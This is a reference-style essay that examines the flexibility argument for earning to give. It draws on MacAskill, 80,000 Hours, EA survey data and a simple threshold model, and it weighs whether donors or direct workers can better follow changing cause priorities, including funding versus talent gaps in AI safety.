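# The flexibility argument for earning to give

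## Earning to give and the arguments first made for it

Earning to give means taking a higher-paid job in order to donate a large share of the income. It is an alternative to direct work, in which people tackle a problem such as global poverty or factory farming themselves, for example as researchers, civil servants or charity staff. The idea became widely known through effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find out how their time and money can do the most good, and through 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit in that movement.

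80,000 Hours' current guide, *Earning to give*, sets three conditions for the path. The person must take a job that pays more than they would otherwise have earned and that they believe is morally neutral or positive. They must donate a large fraction of the extra earnings, typically 20 to 50 percent of their total salary. The money must go to organisations they think are highly effective, which for 80,000 Hours means groups that are short of funds and work on big, neglected problems.

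Most people who earn to give hold ordinary professional jobs. Jeff Kaufman, the guide's main example, was a software engineer at Google who earned about $250,000 a year and gave away half. At the time, the head of a nonprofit might earn $65,000, so Kaufman's donations would have covered almost two such salaries. The practice is much older than the name. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, told his followers in the 18th century to gain, save and give all they could, and Friedrich Engels took a management job in textile manufacturing to support Karl Marx while Marx wrote *Das Kapital*.

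### Sophie's two job offers

The academic case comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013; in print 2014) asked which career a person has most altruistic reason to choose, leaving aside what anyone is obliged to do. He argued that a well-paid, morally innocuous job combined with large donations typically does more good than a job in the charity sector.

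His example is Sophie, a graduate with two job offers. She can work for a charity as a doctor in the developing world, earning an average of $50,000 a year over her lifetime. Or she can enter a lucrative career with an expected average of $150,000 a year, give two thirds of it to the best charities she knows of, and live on the remaining $50,000, which leaves her with the same standard of living.

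MacAskill thought the exact salaries didn't matter as long as the expected gap was large. Senior people in finance can earn hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars a year, which raises expected earnings in the field. He conceded that the gap between median earnings might well be smaller than threefold, so part of the case rests on the minority of entrants who do very well.

Start with the pay gap. Sophie's $100,000 in donations would pay for someone to do the charity job in her place and for a second charity worker besides, so she makes twice the difference she would have made by taking the job. (This counts salaries only. An employer also pays for offices, equipment and managers, so the real ratio would be somewhat lower.)

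Money is also fungible: it can go to almost any purpose. MacAskill cited figures from the Disease Control Priorities Project, a large comparison of health programmes in poor countries, in which the best programmes produce 60 times as much benefit as the median one for the same resources. A donor can give to the best programme she has heard of, while a job applicant needs a vacancy and an employer who wants her. On those figures, a donation equal to half a charity worker's salary would do about 30 times as much good at the best programme as the whole salary does at the median one.

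Another argument is replaceability. Charity jobs attract many applicants, and if Sophie turns one down, somebody else will take it. If she would save ten lives a week in the job and the runner-up would save nine, taking it saves only one extra life a week. Someone else would also take the lucrative job if she turned it down, but that person would probably give away very little, and seldom to the best causes. Nearly all of Sophie's donations are therefore money that charities would not otherwise have received.

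MacAskill's remaining argument is the flexibility argument, which appeals to uncertainty. He argues that nobody can be sure which causes will look most important in 30 years, and that a donor can change direction more easily than a worker can. This is easy to confuse with the point about fungibility, which is that Sophie can pick the best charity today because money is fungible. The flexibility argument is that she can pick again later.

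### Where the factor of 40 comes from

MacAskill combined his arguments into a single guess, which he called conservative, that Sophie would do 40 times as much good by donating as by taking the charity job. As a donor, she would fund two workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and so do 20 times the good that the job produces. He also supposed that half of the job's good would happen without her. Taking the job would therefore add only the other half, which doubles the ratio from 20 to 40.

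None of these numbers is a measurement, and the result depends mostly on the ten. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), by Benjamin Todd, another of its co-founders, compares data sets on health, education, social policy and climate. In the larger data sets, the top 2.5 percent of programmes were roughly 20 to 200 times as cost-effective as the median, but only about 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean. The mean is the right comparison for someone who ends up at a charity more or less by chance, because it takes into account the few excellent programmes, which raise it well above the median.

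Todd thought the raw data exaggerated even that gap. Overall, he estimated that the best measurable programmes in an area are 3 to 10 times better than the mean, and that the spread is probably wider among work whose effects nobody can measure in advance. MacAskill's factor of ten is at the top of Todd's range for measurable programmes. Using three instead reduces the total from 40 to 12. MacAskill thought a person was unlikely to get a job at the very best charity, but some people do, and for them the factor is one and the total is four.

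Donors can also choose between causes, where the differences can be larger than those within a cause. In Todd's data, the average health programme in poor countries bought about 25 times as much healthy life for the money as the average British public health programme. The figure of ten could therefore be too low for someone whose realistic alternative was a public health job in Britain.

The factor of two for replaceability has held up less well. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Todd called replaceability a relatively weak argument for earning to give. An employer who loses its first choice may find nobody suitable at the same salary, or the first choice may be far better than the second. And if Sophie takes the job, the runner-up is free to do good somewhere else, which MacAskill's arithmetic ignores. If the charity would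 have left Sophie's post empty, the factor is one, and the 40 becomes 20. Todd still held that people who donate 30 percent or more of their income are very hard to replace as donors, but he apologised for the organisation's earlier, simpler account, which he feared had put some people off jobs at high-impact organisations.

MacAskill wrote that his four arguments multiply together, but he put numbers on only three of them, leaving uncertainty about future priorities out of the calculation. The figure of 40 assumes that Sophie's first choice of charity stays the right one, and he did not estimate how much the freedom to switch would add. In a 2015 article, Todd ranked flexibility among the stronger reasons for earning to give and thought it "could easily boost [donations'] expected value several fold", but he did not show how he arrived at this.

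### More money or more people

In his estimate of two workers, MacAskill also assumes that a charity needs only the money for their salaries to hire them. Whether this is true depends on what the charity already has, and so on what economists call value at the margin, the value of the next unit of something rather than the average unit. *EA Concept*, an introductory explainer from the effective altruism movement, illustrates this with water and diamonds. People die without water, so its average value is enormous, but hardly anyone in a rich country would swap a diamond for one more gallon. Career choices are also marginal, because each adds one worker, or one person's donations, to what a cause already has.

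A field is funding-constrained if extra money would help it more than extra suitable people would, and talent-constrained if the reverse is true. *Constraints on effective altruism*, an entry in the movement's online wiki, compares two organisations that each have ten staff and want to grow. Organisation A has $5 million a year and has spent a year trying to hire without finding anyone suitable. Organisation B has less than $1 million, which barely covers its costs, and has had to turn away good applicants. Sophie's $100,000 a year would let B hire people. It would do very little for A, although A might gladly hire Sophie herself.

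Todd proposed a more exact test in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). A cause is constrained by a type of talent if one more worker with that talent would produce much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary. One objection is that a charity with money could just offer higher pay. Todd agreed that money can always be exchanged for talent at some rate, but said the rate is bad in a talent-constrained field because the pay has to be unusually high or the training takes years.

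80,000 Hours asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for one especially good researcher. The lowest answer was about £100,000, and two were in the millions. These are only four stated preferences, and none of the professors had to give up any funding. In 2019 the organisation added that naming the particular skills a field lacks is more useful than talking about "talent" in general.

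If the charities Sophie might support are mostly like B, her donations create jobs that would not otherwise exist, and something like MacAskill's calculation holds. If they are mostly like A, they may not be able to find the two extra workers. 80,000 Hours raises the same doubt about Kaufman. His salary could have paid for nonprofit leaders, but there may not have been any good ones who needed funding in the areas he cared about.

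### How the advice changed

In its early years 80,000 Hours led its marketing with earning to give, and its staff believed that at least a large proportion of people should aim to do it for the long term. By July 2015 they had changed their minds. MacAskill and three colleagues each estimated what share of altruistic graduates from good universities, open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. MacAskill and Roman Duda said 15 percent, Todd said 20 and Rob Wiblin said 10 (80,000 Hours, 2015). MacAskill presented the estimates as only a straw poll.

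MacAskill's reasons were mostly that money had become less scarce. Effective altruist organisations reported more trouble finding people than funds. Some successful earners could already pay several salaries each, and Good Ventures, a foundation with billions of dollars, planned to spend most of its wealth over the following 30 to 40 years. He also argued that many people want to help only in ways that fit a well-paid career they already enjoy, so those willing to do anything should probably look for something more neglected. He made an exception for anyone who thinks that direct cash transfers to very poor people are among the best uses of resources. Such programmes can absorb a great deal of money, so on that view the right share of people earning to give would be higher.

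Wildeford (2015), in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give* (Hurford was then his surname), disagreed with the new figure and suggested closer to 50 percent, perhaps as much as 80. In his article on talent gaps, Todd responded to a proposal for the same range, which he attributed to the choice of example. The Against Malaria Foundation needs only a couple of people to run it and can spend millions of dollars, so a movement modelled on it would need several donors for every worker. But GiveWell, the charity evaluator that recommends the foundation, had selected it because it could use more money. GiveWell was short of people, and a movement modelled on GiveWell would need mostly workers. Todd seems right that neither organisation represents the whole movement, so no single percentage can be correct without a view about which causes matter most.

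The advice on harmful jobs changed too. MacAskill's paper defended some morally controversial careers, such as engineering for a petrochemical company, when they pay sufficiently more than innocuous ones. 80,000 Hours now recommends against taking a job one thinks might be harmful in order to donate. In its guide, the organization cites Sam Bankman-Fried, whom it once featured with approval, as a warning. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX with the stated goal of earning to give, and it went bankrupt with billions of dollars of customers' money missing.

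The guide now says that earning to give is not "typically the best way to make an impact", but that many people should at least consider it. Kaufman left Google in 2022 to work on a system for detecting new pandemics in wastewater, and he and his wife now expect most of their impact to come from their work.

In the 2014 survey of the effective altruism movement, about 34 percent of those who named a career said they were aiming to earn to give. In 2022, about 10 percent of respondents gave it as their main career strategy for having an impact, and in 2024, 15 percent did, second only to research. Tremlett (2025), in *Debate*, cited the 2024 figure in asking members of the movement whether enough of them were earning to give, but cautioned that the figure depends heavily on how earning to give is defined. Some of the 15 percent have probably pledged a tenth of their income and are not trying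 to raise their earnings.

The survey does not show that the movement had hit the 2015 target. MacAskill and his colleagues were referring to graduates willing to take any job, while the survey covers everyone who chose to answer it, including people who would never have considered direct work.

The advice has consistently treated uncertainty about causes as a reason to earn to give. When Todd called for less earning to give in 2015, he still recommended it to people who were "extremely uncertain about which causes to support", and the current guide lists being very uncertain about which problems are most pressing among the main reasons to consider it.

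## The case that donations can follow changing priorities

A graduate who chooses a career at 22 will probably still be working at 52. In his uncertainty argument, MacAskill expects new evidence and ethical arguments to change people's views about which cause is best over that time, and new ways of doing good to appear. For example, relieving global poverty might look best now, but the graduate might later learn that some method of fighting climate change does more good with the same resources. If she donates, she can send her next payment to green technology, whereas she would find it hard to move into that field if she had become an aid worker.

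Sophie benefits from being free to switch causes only if she expects to learn something. If she expected to stay exactly as unsure as she is now, she would never have a reason to switch, and the freedom to do so would be worth nothing. Economists call this benefit option value, the extra value of a choice that leaves one free to act on what one learns later. Fungibility, by contrast, would help her even if she were certain of her cause for life.

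80,000 Hours now argues more broadly that donors can switch between causes, between solutions to the same problem, and between organisations working on the same solution, and that the best choice can change at every level. Even someone who is sure that malaria matters most may later want to move her money from bednets to a new vaccine. The guide adds that neglected fields are small and hard to enter. Many people see no easy route into AI alignment (making AI systems reliably act as people intend), but they can pay for someone else to work on it. Donors have this advantage from their first donation, so it is partly a point about fungibility. It also matters for flexibility because a newly recognised priority is likely to be a small field.

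In "Earning keeps options open," a section of an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik argues that wealth stays useful if a person's moral views or factual beliefs change. He also argues that moving from a corporate job to a nonprofit is easier than the reverse, because nonprofits would love to hire a former McKinsey consultant, but McKinsey may be wary of a former animal activist. Savings also let someone start a nonprofit before it has any funders. A person who has already donated the money no longer has that last option.

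### How often priorities change

Many people in the effective altruism movement change their minds about which cause to prioritise. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 42 percent of the 1,944 people who answered the question said they now prioritised a different cause from the one they favoured when they joined. Those who switched had been in the movement for only 3.6 years on average. Most had moved away from global poverty, and just over half had moved towards reducing catastrophic risks and protecting the long-term future.

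The movement's average opinion moved the same way. Global health and poverty was clearly the top cause in the 2015 survey. Pedersen and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024* that by 2024 respondents rated risks from AI about as highly, with about 70 percent calling each a top or near-top priority. The 2019 question is better evidence of how many individuals changed their minds, because the averages can also change as people join and leave the movement.

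Neither survey shows that the new priorities are better than the old ones. Highly engaged members were more likely to have switched, which could mean that they had heard more arguments or had picked up their friends' views. If donors are only following a fashion, they gain nothing from being able to redirect their donations quickly. In *When should an effective altruist donate?*, MacAskill suggests deferring to one's future values if they come from careful reflection, discussion and moral argument. He would be suspicious of someone who grew richer and then decided that people have no strong duty to help others.

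Priorities can also change in strength without changing order. 80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it decided to concentrate its new work on them only in 2025, as it explained in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most intellectual work about as well as people. The organisation thought AGI might arrive within a decade, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. A donor who agreed could have redirected their giving within a week, while someone ten years into a career in global health could not have changed fields that quickly.

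Jeff Kaufman's *Donations*, a list of the gifts he and his wife, Julia Wise, have made, shows how donors can respond to changing priorities. The couple gave to Oxfam America from 2008 to 2010. They began giving regularly to the Against Malaria Foundation in 2012, and later gave a great deal to groups that build the effective altruism movement. In January and February 2026 they gave about $150,000 to three organisations, including the Secure AI Project and the AI Policy Network. They didn't need to retrain to make these changes. But Kaufman had also changed his own work, moving from Google to pandemic detection, so he is not a clear example of someone who could redirect his donations but not his work.

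### Saving now and giving later

A donation is flexible only until the donor makes it. Kaufman can't redirect the money he gave Oxfam in 2010, any more than an aid worker can take back a year's work. People who expect to learn a lot can therefore gain more flexibility by investing their money and giving it later, a strategy that members of the movement call earning to save.

MacAskill uses a small calculation to show that waiting can pay even if the best opportunities are getting worse. A dollar given today does 1 unit of good. Each year there is a 10 percent chance that a new opportunity worth 2 units will appear, and if it doesn't, the best existing opportunity loses a fifth of its value. After seven years, the chance that the new opportunity has appeared is 52 percent. A donor who waits for it can expect 0.52 × 2 = 1.04 units, slightly more than from giving at once. (The sum ignores what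 the money could still do if nothing turned up. If the donor then gives to the best opportunity left, waiting comes out ahead after five years.)

His example of a possible new opportunity is the gene drive, a technique for spreading a genetic change through a wild population, which might allow donors to pay for eradicating malaria. Investment returns also help, but he thinks they probably matter less than better knowledge. At a real return of 5 percent, money grows 4.3-fold in 30 years, while learning about bednets would let a donor who began with life-saving programmes in the United States save 2,000 times as many lives with the same money. He bases this on an estimated cost of $3,500 to save a life with bednets and about $7 million for the American government to save one more life at home.

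People who save money to donate later may end up keeping it. Both MacAskill and Tomasik suggest a donor-advised fund, an account that can pay out only to registered charities but lets the donor decide later which ones. This protects against the temptation to keep the money, but it is less flexible than ordinary savings. It couldn't have made the gifts to political candidates that Kaufman and Wise made in 2025, and it can't support a donor who wants to retrain.

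That second use of savings is the main point of Raymond Arnold's *Earning to Save (Give 1%, Save 10%)* (2018). Arnold advises newcomers to give about 1 percent and save at least 10 percent until they have enough to live comfortably for one to three years without a salary. He recalls an unsourced story about someone at a hedge fund who donated all their earnings, then wanted to start a global poverty project and had to ask others to fund it.

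Donors concerned about AI especially disagree about how long to wait. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill argues that philanthropists should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems would rapidly speed up AI research. He thinks investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times, and that charities could by then use AI in place of staff they struggle to hire. He considers the case much weaker for small donors, who include most people who earn to give.

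Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports MacAskill's estimate that a large donor might give 5 percent of their budget before the end of 2029, and argues for 30 to 50 percent. Many future donors already hold their wealth in AI companies. Carol N points out that if everyone's investments grow tenfold, a donor who waits will have ten times the money but the same share of the total. Early gifts also give organisations time to grow and let donors learn what works.

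Kaufman and Wise made a similar judgement when they drew on savings to give 81 percent of their 2025 income. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026), Kaufman explains that they saw a critical period for AI and expected people enriched by the boom to give more soon. They could give this much only because they had not donated everything earlier.

A donor who can't tell which side is right could spread the donations over several years. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, assumes that donations will stop mattering once AI has transformed the world. If that is equally likely to happen in five years or in ten, he would give 15 percent of the original sum in each of the first five years and 5 percent in each of the next five.

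### What has to be true

For flexibility to favour earning to give, five conditions must hold:

- Priorities change during the person's career.
- The donor notices in time to redirect a good part of the giving.
- Money loses less of its value in the move than labour does.
- The money is still useful where it arrives.
- The donor is still giving.

Donors can follow changing priorities only if they notice the changes. Tomasik points out that people who work for a charity or do research may learn things about what is effective that they would never have learned as corporate lawyers. He suggests that salaries in the two sectors might differ by a factor of 3 to 15, while the cost-effectiveness of donations can differ by a factor of 20 to 100, so better information may be worth more than better pay. Donors can make up for some of this by befriending or hiring experts, though someone still has to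 learn what is effective.

He also says that a very new cause may have no charity to fund and nobody suitable to hire, so the only way to help is to do the work oneself. This limits 80,000 Hours' point about small fields, because a field can be so small that it is hard for money to enter as well.

### A model of the choice

A simple model, devised for this reference with invented numbers, shows how much these conditions matter. At the start of a career, a year of donations does *d* times as much good as a year of direct work. With probability *p*, the top priority changes once, when a fraction *f* of the career remains. After the change, a year of direct work has *w* times its former value (the retained value of work), and a year of donations has *m* times its former value (the retained value of money).

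Let a full career of direct work with no change of priorities be worth 1. A change removes 1 − *w* of the value of the remaining fraction *f*, and it happens with probability *p*, so the expected value of direct work is 1 − *pf*(1 − *w*). By the same reasoning, the expected value of earning to give is *d*[1 − *pf*(1 − *m*)]. Earning to give therefore does more good if

*d* > [1 − *pf*(1 − *w*)] / [1 − *pf*(1 − *m*)].

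The right-hand side is a threshold. If priorities never changed, it would be 1, and donations would have to be worth more than direct work from the start. In the base case, priorities have a 50% chance of changing halfway through the career, and money keeps all its value.

| Case | *p* | *f* | *w* | *m* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, transferable skills | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.90 |
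| Base case, specialised skills | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.775 |
| Base case, skills worth nothing afterwards | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Late change, specialised skills | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.955 |
| Money and work lose equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| Money loses more than work | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.06 |

With *w* at 0.6, earning to give is better if donations start out worth more than 90 percent as much as direct work. For a specialist whose work keeps only a tenth of its value, the threshold is 77.5 percent. It can't fall below 75 percent in the base case, because the worker has an even chance of losing at most half a career's value, an expected loss of at most a quarter. So flexibility can decide a close choice, but it can't justify earning to give when donations are worth half as much as the person's own work. On MacAskill's estimate for Sophie, *d* is 40, so she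 should earn to give whether or not priorities change.

Flexibility helps the donor only if money keeps a larger share of its value after a change in priorities (*m*) than work does (*w*). If both shares are 0.6, flexibility makes no difference, however likely a change is. If *m* is smaller than *w*, uncertainty about causes is a reason for direct work. Showing that careers are hard to redirect is therefore not enough.

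The classic argument assumes that *m* is at least 1. MacAskill says that a donor can easily switch causes, and he mentions no loss of value from switching. Redirecting the payment is easy, but *m* also depends on how much good another dollar does in the new cause, which depends on how much money that cause already has and whether anyone can use more.

The value of *m* can also be greater than 1, as in MacAskill's climate example, where the donor discovers a cause better than the old one ever was. If the new cause does ten times as much good per dollar, and the aid worker stays in poverty relief and is as useful as before, then *m* is 10, *w* is 1 and the base-case threshold drops to 0.31. Todd's belief that flexibility could raise the value of donations several-fold is plausible if such discoveries are likely. When *m* is 1, donations have an advantage over direct work of at most a third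 in the base case.

The timing of the change also matters. If only a tenth of the career remains, the specialist's threshold is 0.955 instead of 0.775, because there is little work left to lose and little giving left to redirect. A donor who takes years to notice a change also loses part of the benefit. But in the model, people donate as they earn. Someone who has instead saved since the start of their career can still direct all of that money to the new cause, even if the change comes in their last year of work.

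## Whether workers can switch too, and whether donors do

The flexibility argument assumes that workers cannot easily change fields. Jonah Sinick, a former research analyst at GiveWell, challenged this in a 2013 essay arguing that most people can do more good through their work than through donations. 80,000 Hours welcomed the essay and reprinted its main arguments in *Why Earning to Give is often not the best option*.

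Sinick pointed out that a promising project can fail in many ways, which are each unlikely but together greatly reduce its expected value. A worker sees such a failure first-hand and can change jobs, whereas a donor may never learn of it. His example is someone who goes to medical school to perform cleft palate surgery in poor countries. If the operations do less good than expected, the surgeon can switch to cataract surgery, work in a poor community in a rich country, join a biotech company or go into clinical research.

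Carl Shulman replied in the comments that this "seems exactly wrong". He wrote that donations switch "rapidly and en masse" when GiveWell changes its recommendations and explains why. He said the same of Giving What We Can, which runs a public pledge to donate 10 percent of one's income. Workers, by contrast, spend years building experience and qualifications in one field. Someone who does a PhD in cancer biology and then decides that renewable energy is more important has largely wasted those years.

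Sinick answered that charities differ less in cost-effectiveness than they seem to, which makes the freedom to switch between them less valuable, though he admitted that he had discussed only global health. He saw the wasted PhD as more a reason to build skills that transfer between causes than a reason to earn to give.

Sinick and Shulman were partly talking about different kinds of change. Sinick's surgeon stays in medicine, and every alternative listed uses the medical degree. The example shows that workers can abandon a failing project, but a surgeon who comes to believe that AI is the bigger problem has no similar set of alternatives. Shulman's evidence has a similar limit, because a donor who follows GiveWell from one charity to another usually stays within global health.

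### How much of a career carries over

Sinick's point about transferable skills is a claim about *w*, the retained value of work in the model. For Shulman's biologist, *w* is close to zero at first, since a solar company has little use for an expert on tumours. But she can retrain. Suppose she changes her mind halfway through a 30-year career, spends five years on a second doctorate and is then as useful as she was before. She is productive for ten of the remaining 15 years, so *w* is about 0.67.

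That is generous to her, because she would be a beginner in a field where people her age have a 15-year start, and many people in their late thirties can't live on a student's income. But *w* stays as low as 0.1 only if she never really establishes herself in the new field. It also depends on which field she chooses. In pandemic prevention, she could still use many of her laboratory methods.

A manager loses much less by switching. 80,000 Hours concedes in its guide that a great manager at a nonprofit working on biorisk, the danger of catastrophic pandemics, could probably move to building organisations that work on climate change. The manager would have to learn a new subject and make new contacts. If that reduces the value of the manager's remaining work by a tenth, *w* is 0.9, and in the base case donations would have to start out worth 97.5 percent as much as the manager's own work, so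 flexibility hardly affects the choice.

Sinick's answer therefore works for people who can acquire general skills without giving up much else, but some people would give up a lot. Under the same assumptions, a specialist whose *w* is 0.1 does as much good over a whole career as the manager if the specialist starts out about 26 percent more useful. The biomedical professors whom 80,000 Hours questioned evidently thought the right specialist could be worth far more than an ordinary salary. Such a person has a good reason to specialise and accept the risk.

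### Who knows where the money should go

Sinick's claim that workers learn more than donors is separate from whether workers can switch. In the 2025 debate that Tremlett opened on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, a participant called calebp made a similar point about donations. He argued that direct work gives people much more exposure to great giving opportunities and is often better for learning about the problems themselves. On this view, a charity worker with $5,000 to give might place it better than an engineer would place $20,000.

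But donors can rely on other people's knowledge. Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise had given roughly $2 million by the end of 2022, about half of it to charities that GiveWell recommends, and they didn't need to work in malaria control to find those charities. A donor can also give to a fund whose managers choose the grants. Later in the debate, calebp wrote that he did not know how to value the information advantage of direct work, and hoped that EA Funds, which runs such funds, made that advantage "a little less important".

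Another commenter on Sinick's essay doubted that people in the field notice failures better than GiveWell does. The commenter argued that these workers know only their own field, and often only their own part of an operation, so they have little to compare it with. Sinick agreed, but thought that someone could study the wider picture before choosing a career and then also learn from the work.

Insiders probably know more about which project in their field should get the next grant. They are less well placed to judge whether the whole field should still be a priority, and their jobs give them a reason not to ask. The flexibility argument depends mostly on that second judgement. Funds don't fully solve the problem, because the managers of a fund devoted to one cause are unlikely to advise its donors to switch to another.

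### How much earners give

Most people who say they are earning to give donate far less than the 20 to 50 percent of salary in 80,000 Hours' definition. In Tremlett's debate, David Moss of Rethink Priorities posted figures from the 2020 survey of the movement. The median self-described earner had given 4.58 percent of their income, and $2,000 in total. About 30 percent had given a tenth or more of their income. About 13 percent had given nothing, and 21 percent had given $20,000 or more.

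For comparison, Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that the median among everyone who reported their donations was about 3 percent of income. At the median, people who described themselves as earning to give donated only a slightly larger share of their income than the rest of the movement.

Moss's explanation is that many of the earners were newcomers. Those who had joined between 2009 and 2014 gave a median of around 20 percent, and around $20,000, which just meets 80,000 Hours' definition. This is encouraging if today's newcomers behave the same way after six or ten years. But people who joined early and then lost interest have mostly stopped answering the survey. Rethink Priorities warns that the link between donations and time in the movement may reflect who stays as much as any change in how much people give.

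Some of the low figures may also come from people who are investing to give later. Huw Thomas, reporting on the 2017 survey, suggested this as the reason for earners' low median donation. A survey of annual donations can't distinguish these people from those who have given up on the plan.

The survey has no newer figures to settle this. Moss said it had not included direct questions about donation levels since 2020 because space was short, other questions seemed more useful to decision-makers, and income and donations are sensitive subjects.

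The totals look very different from the medians. People earning to give in for-profit jobs made up about 15 percent of those who answered the career question in 2020, but gave nearly half of the money. Much of this is due to a few very large gifts, since 1.3 percent of donors gave 60 percent of all the money respondents donated. Earning to give can therefore matter a great deal to the movement even if the typical person who tries it gives little.

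A modest shortfall in donations is enough to cancel the benefit of flexibility. Suppose someone choosing a career plans donations that would do exactly as much good as their direct work. In the base case, if they give a quarter less than planned over their career, the loss is at least as large as the most they could have gained from flexibility, even compared with a worker whose skills become worthless. Compared with a worker whose *w* is 0.6, a shortfall of a tenth is enough.

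### Whether the giving lasts

80,000 Hours says that when it started, it was very worried that people who intended to earn to give would not donate. It still warns that altruistic goals can fade, especially among colleagues who care little about doing good. To guard against this, it recommends making a public pledge, spending time with other donors and working somewhere that giving is not considered strange. It reports that over ten years it has seen many people who took such measures stick to their plans, but it doesn't say how many did not.

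Pledges help, but people don't always keep them. Rethink Priorities reported that in the 2018 survey, the median person who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge donated 7.22 percent of their income. In 2020, fewer than half of those who had ever pledged reported giving 10 percent in the previous year. Neither figure accurately measures how many people broke the pledge, because some respondents were students or had only just signed.

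Studies that follow the same people give more hopeful results. Thomas tracked 184 people across three surveys and found that their donations grew each year, though he noted that people who stop donating may also stop taking the survey. There is some evidence that this affects the results. Rethink Priorities matched 441 people who answered in both 2019 and 2020, and found that the median person gave about $68 more than planned. Among all respondents, however, the median donation reported a year later was about $450 below the median plan. Rethink Priorities suggested that people who had kept to their plans were more likely to take the next survey.

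Direct workers can also lose their commitment and leave for better-paid jobs. But a charity worker whose enthusiasm fades may stay for the salary and still do useful work, while a donor who loses interest can quickly cancel a standing order without colleagues noticing. The flexibility that makes it easy for donors to switch causes also makes it easy for them to stop giving. A public pledge makes stopping harder, and donors can still change causes if the pledge, like Giving What We Can's, doesn't name a particular charity.

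### Whether donors follow their new priorities

The people who told Rethink Priorities in 2019 that they had changed causes were describing their priorities, not necessarily their donations. Most of them had moved away from global poverty. Yet in the 2020 survey, respondents reported giving about $1.7 million to global poverty charities, four times the $418,000 they reported giving to AI and the long-term future. This suggests that donations shifted more slowly than priorities, if they shifted at all.

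This is weak evidence that donors fail to follow their beliefs. Only about a fifth of respondents said anything about where they gave, and a few large donors could account for the gap. People who care most about AI may also prefer to work on it, or may think that global health charities make better use of small donations. Respondents who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge were more likely than others to have given to animal welfare, the long-term future and building the movement. This shows a willingness to support several causes, but not that anyone switched between them. A better test would match individuals across surveys, as Rethink Priorities did for donation amounts, and check whether those who changed their minds also changed their charities.

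Public donation records can show whether particular donors switch causes. Kaufman and Wise moved their giving from Oxfam to malaria nets and later to AI policy. They are also unusually committed donors. They have publicly pledged 30 percent of their income, have often aimed for 50, and publish both their earnings and their gifts.

Kaufman has made the flexibility argument himself. *Earning to Give Transcript*, a 2016 talk, contrasts a donor with someone who goes into desalination research and later decides that building the effective altruism movement would be better. His own career shows that an earner can redirect labour too. In January 2017 he left Google for Wave, a mobile-money company. He spent part of that summer looking into the risks of superintelligent AI, and by August was going back to Google. In 2022 he left again, for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a pandemic-detection project.

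He could make these moves partly because programming is useful in many places. A programmer who had worked at a charity from the start would have had much the same freedom, so the case supports Sinick's point about transferable skills at least as well as it supports earning to give. In the 2025 debate, a participant called mhendric argued that earning to give and building transferable skills can go together, and that a talented graduate might become a better employee of an effective altruist organisation after two years of earning to give at an ordinary company; calebp thought this was plausible but somewhat overstated.

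Kaufman's last move also lowered the couple's donations, which are still a significant share of their income but much less in total than when he worked at Google. Direct workers in general still have some money to redirect. In the 2020 survey, people who worked at nonprofits affiliated with the movement made up 8 percent of the sample and gave 12 percent of the money.

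## Whether AI safety lacks money or people

Redirecting donations to AI safety, the effort to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, does little good if the field already has more money than it can spend well. In the model, *m* would then be low.

Mark Xu argues in an essay on the EA Forum that money often can't buy the talent a field needs, especially in work on global catastrophic risks. He used to think, as a donor might, that money can always hire more people.

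One reason is that the price of talent rises faster than the talent itself. Xu compares this to the pricing of memory cards. A 512-gigabyte card cost him $65, one with twice the capacity cost $330, and the next size up wasn't generally on sale. An excellent researcher is likewise worth more than two ordinary ones, who lose time coordinating. Employers outside the field also compete for such people. Xu had friends who could expect at least $1 million a year as quantitative traders, and at that salary $10 billion would pay for only 250 research careers of 40 years each.

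Some people wouldn't leave work they love for any salary, and others never look for another job. Funders also want researchers who share their aims, because they can't check most AI safety research closely. They have to trust researchers to drop a project that turns out to be useless, and someone who came for the pay may keep working on it.

In the comments, someone from Rethink Priorities called that organisation a clear counterexample, saying it had used money to hire researchers, some of whom would not otherwise have entered the field, and could have hired more with more money. Another commenter replied that the new staff had not yet produced research that seemed useful, and that other groups had already drawn them into the movement. Both could be right, since an organisation with money can hire quickly if suitable candidates are already waiting, and the number waiting changes from year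 to year.

### How the balance has shifted since 2015

In a 2015 article for 80,000 Hours, Todd used AI safety as one example of why the movement should pay more attention to talent gaps. He wrote that Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for safety research. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, had added $1 million from its main funding partner, Good Ventures, and judged that this covered the remaining good proposals. Todd knew of other wealthy people who wanted to fund research but doubted that there were enough capable researchers.

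By July 2021 the imbalance had grown. In another article for 80,000 Hours, Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruist causes, while the movement was spending about $420 million a year, or roughly 1 percent of that. He used the term "funding overhang" for committed money beyond what anyone can currently spend well. He thought the overhang was clearest in work on the long-term future and in building the movement, and less obvious in global health.

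Todd illustrated the overhang with partly invented numbers. In 2015, $10 billion could produce $200 million a year permanently. If donors employed 30 percent of the movement's 2,500 people at $100,000 each, they would spend $75 million a year and have $125 million left over. Under the same assumptions, $50 billion and 7,500 people in 2021 would leave $775 million, about six times the 2015 surplus, even though the number of people had tripled.

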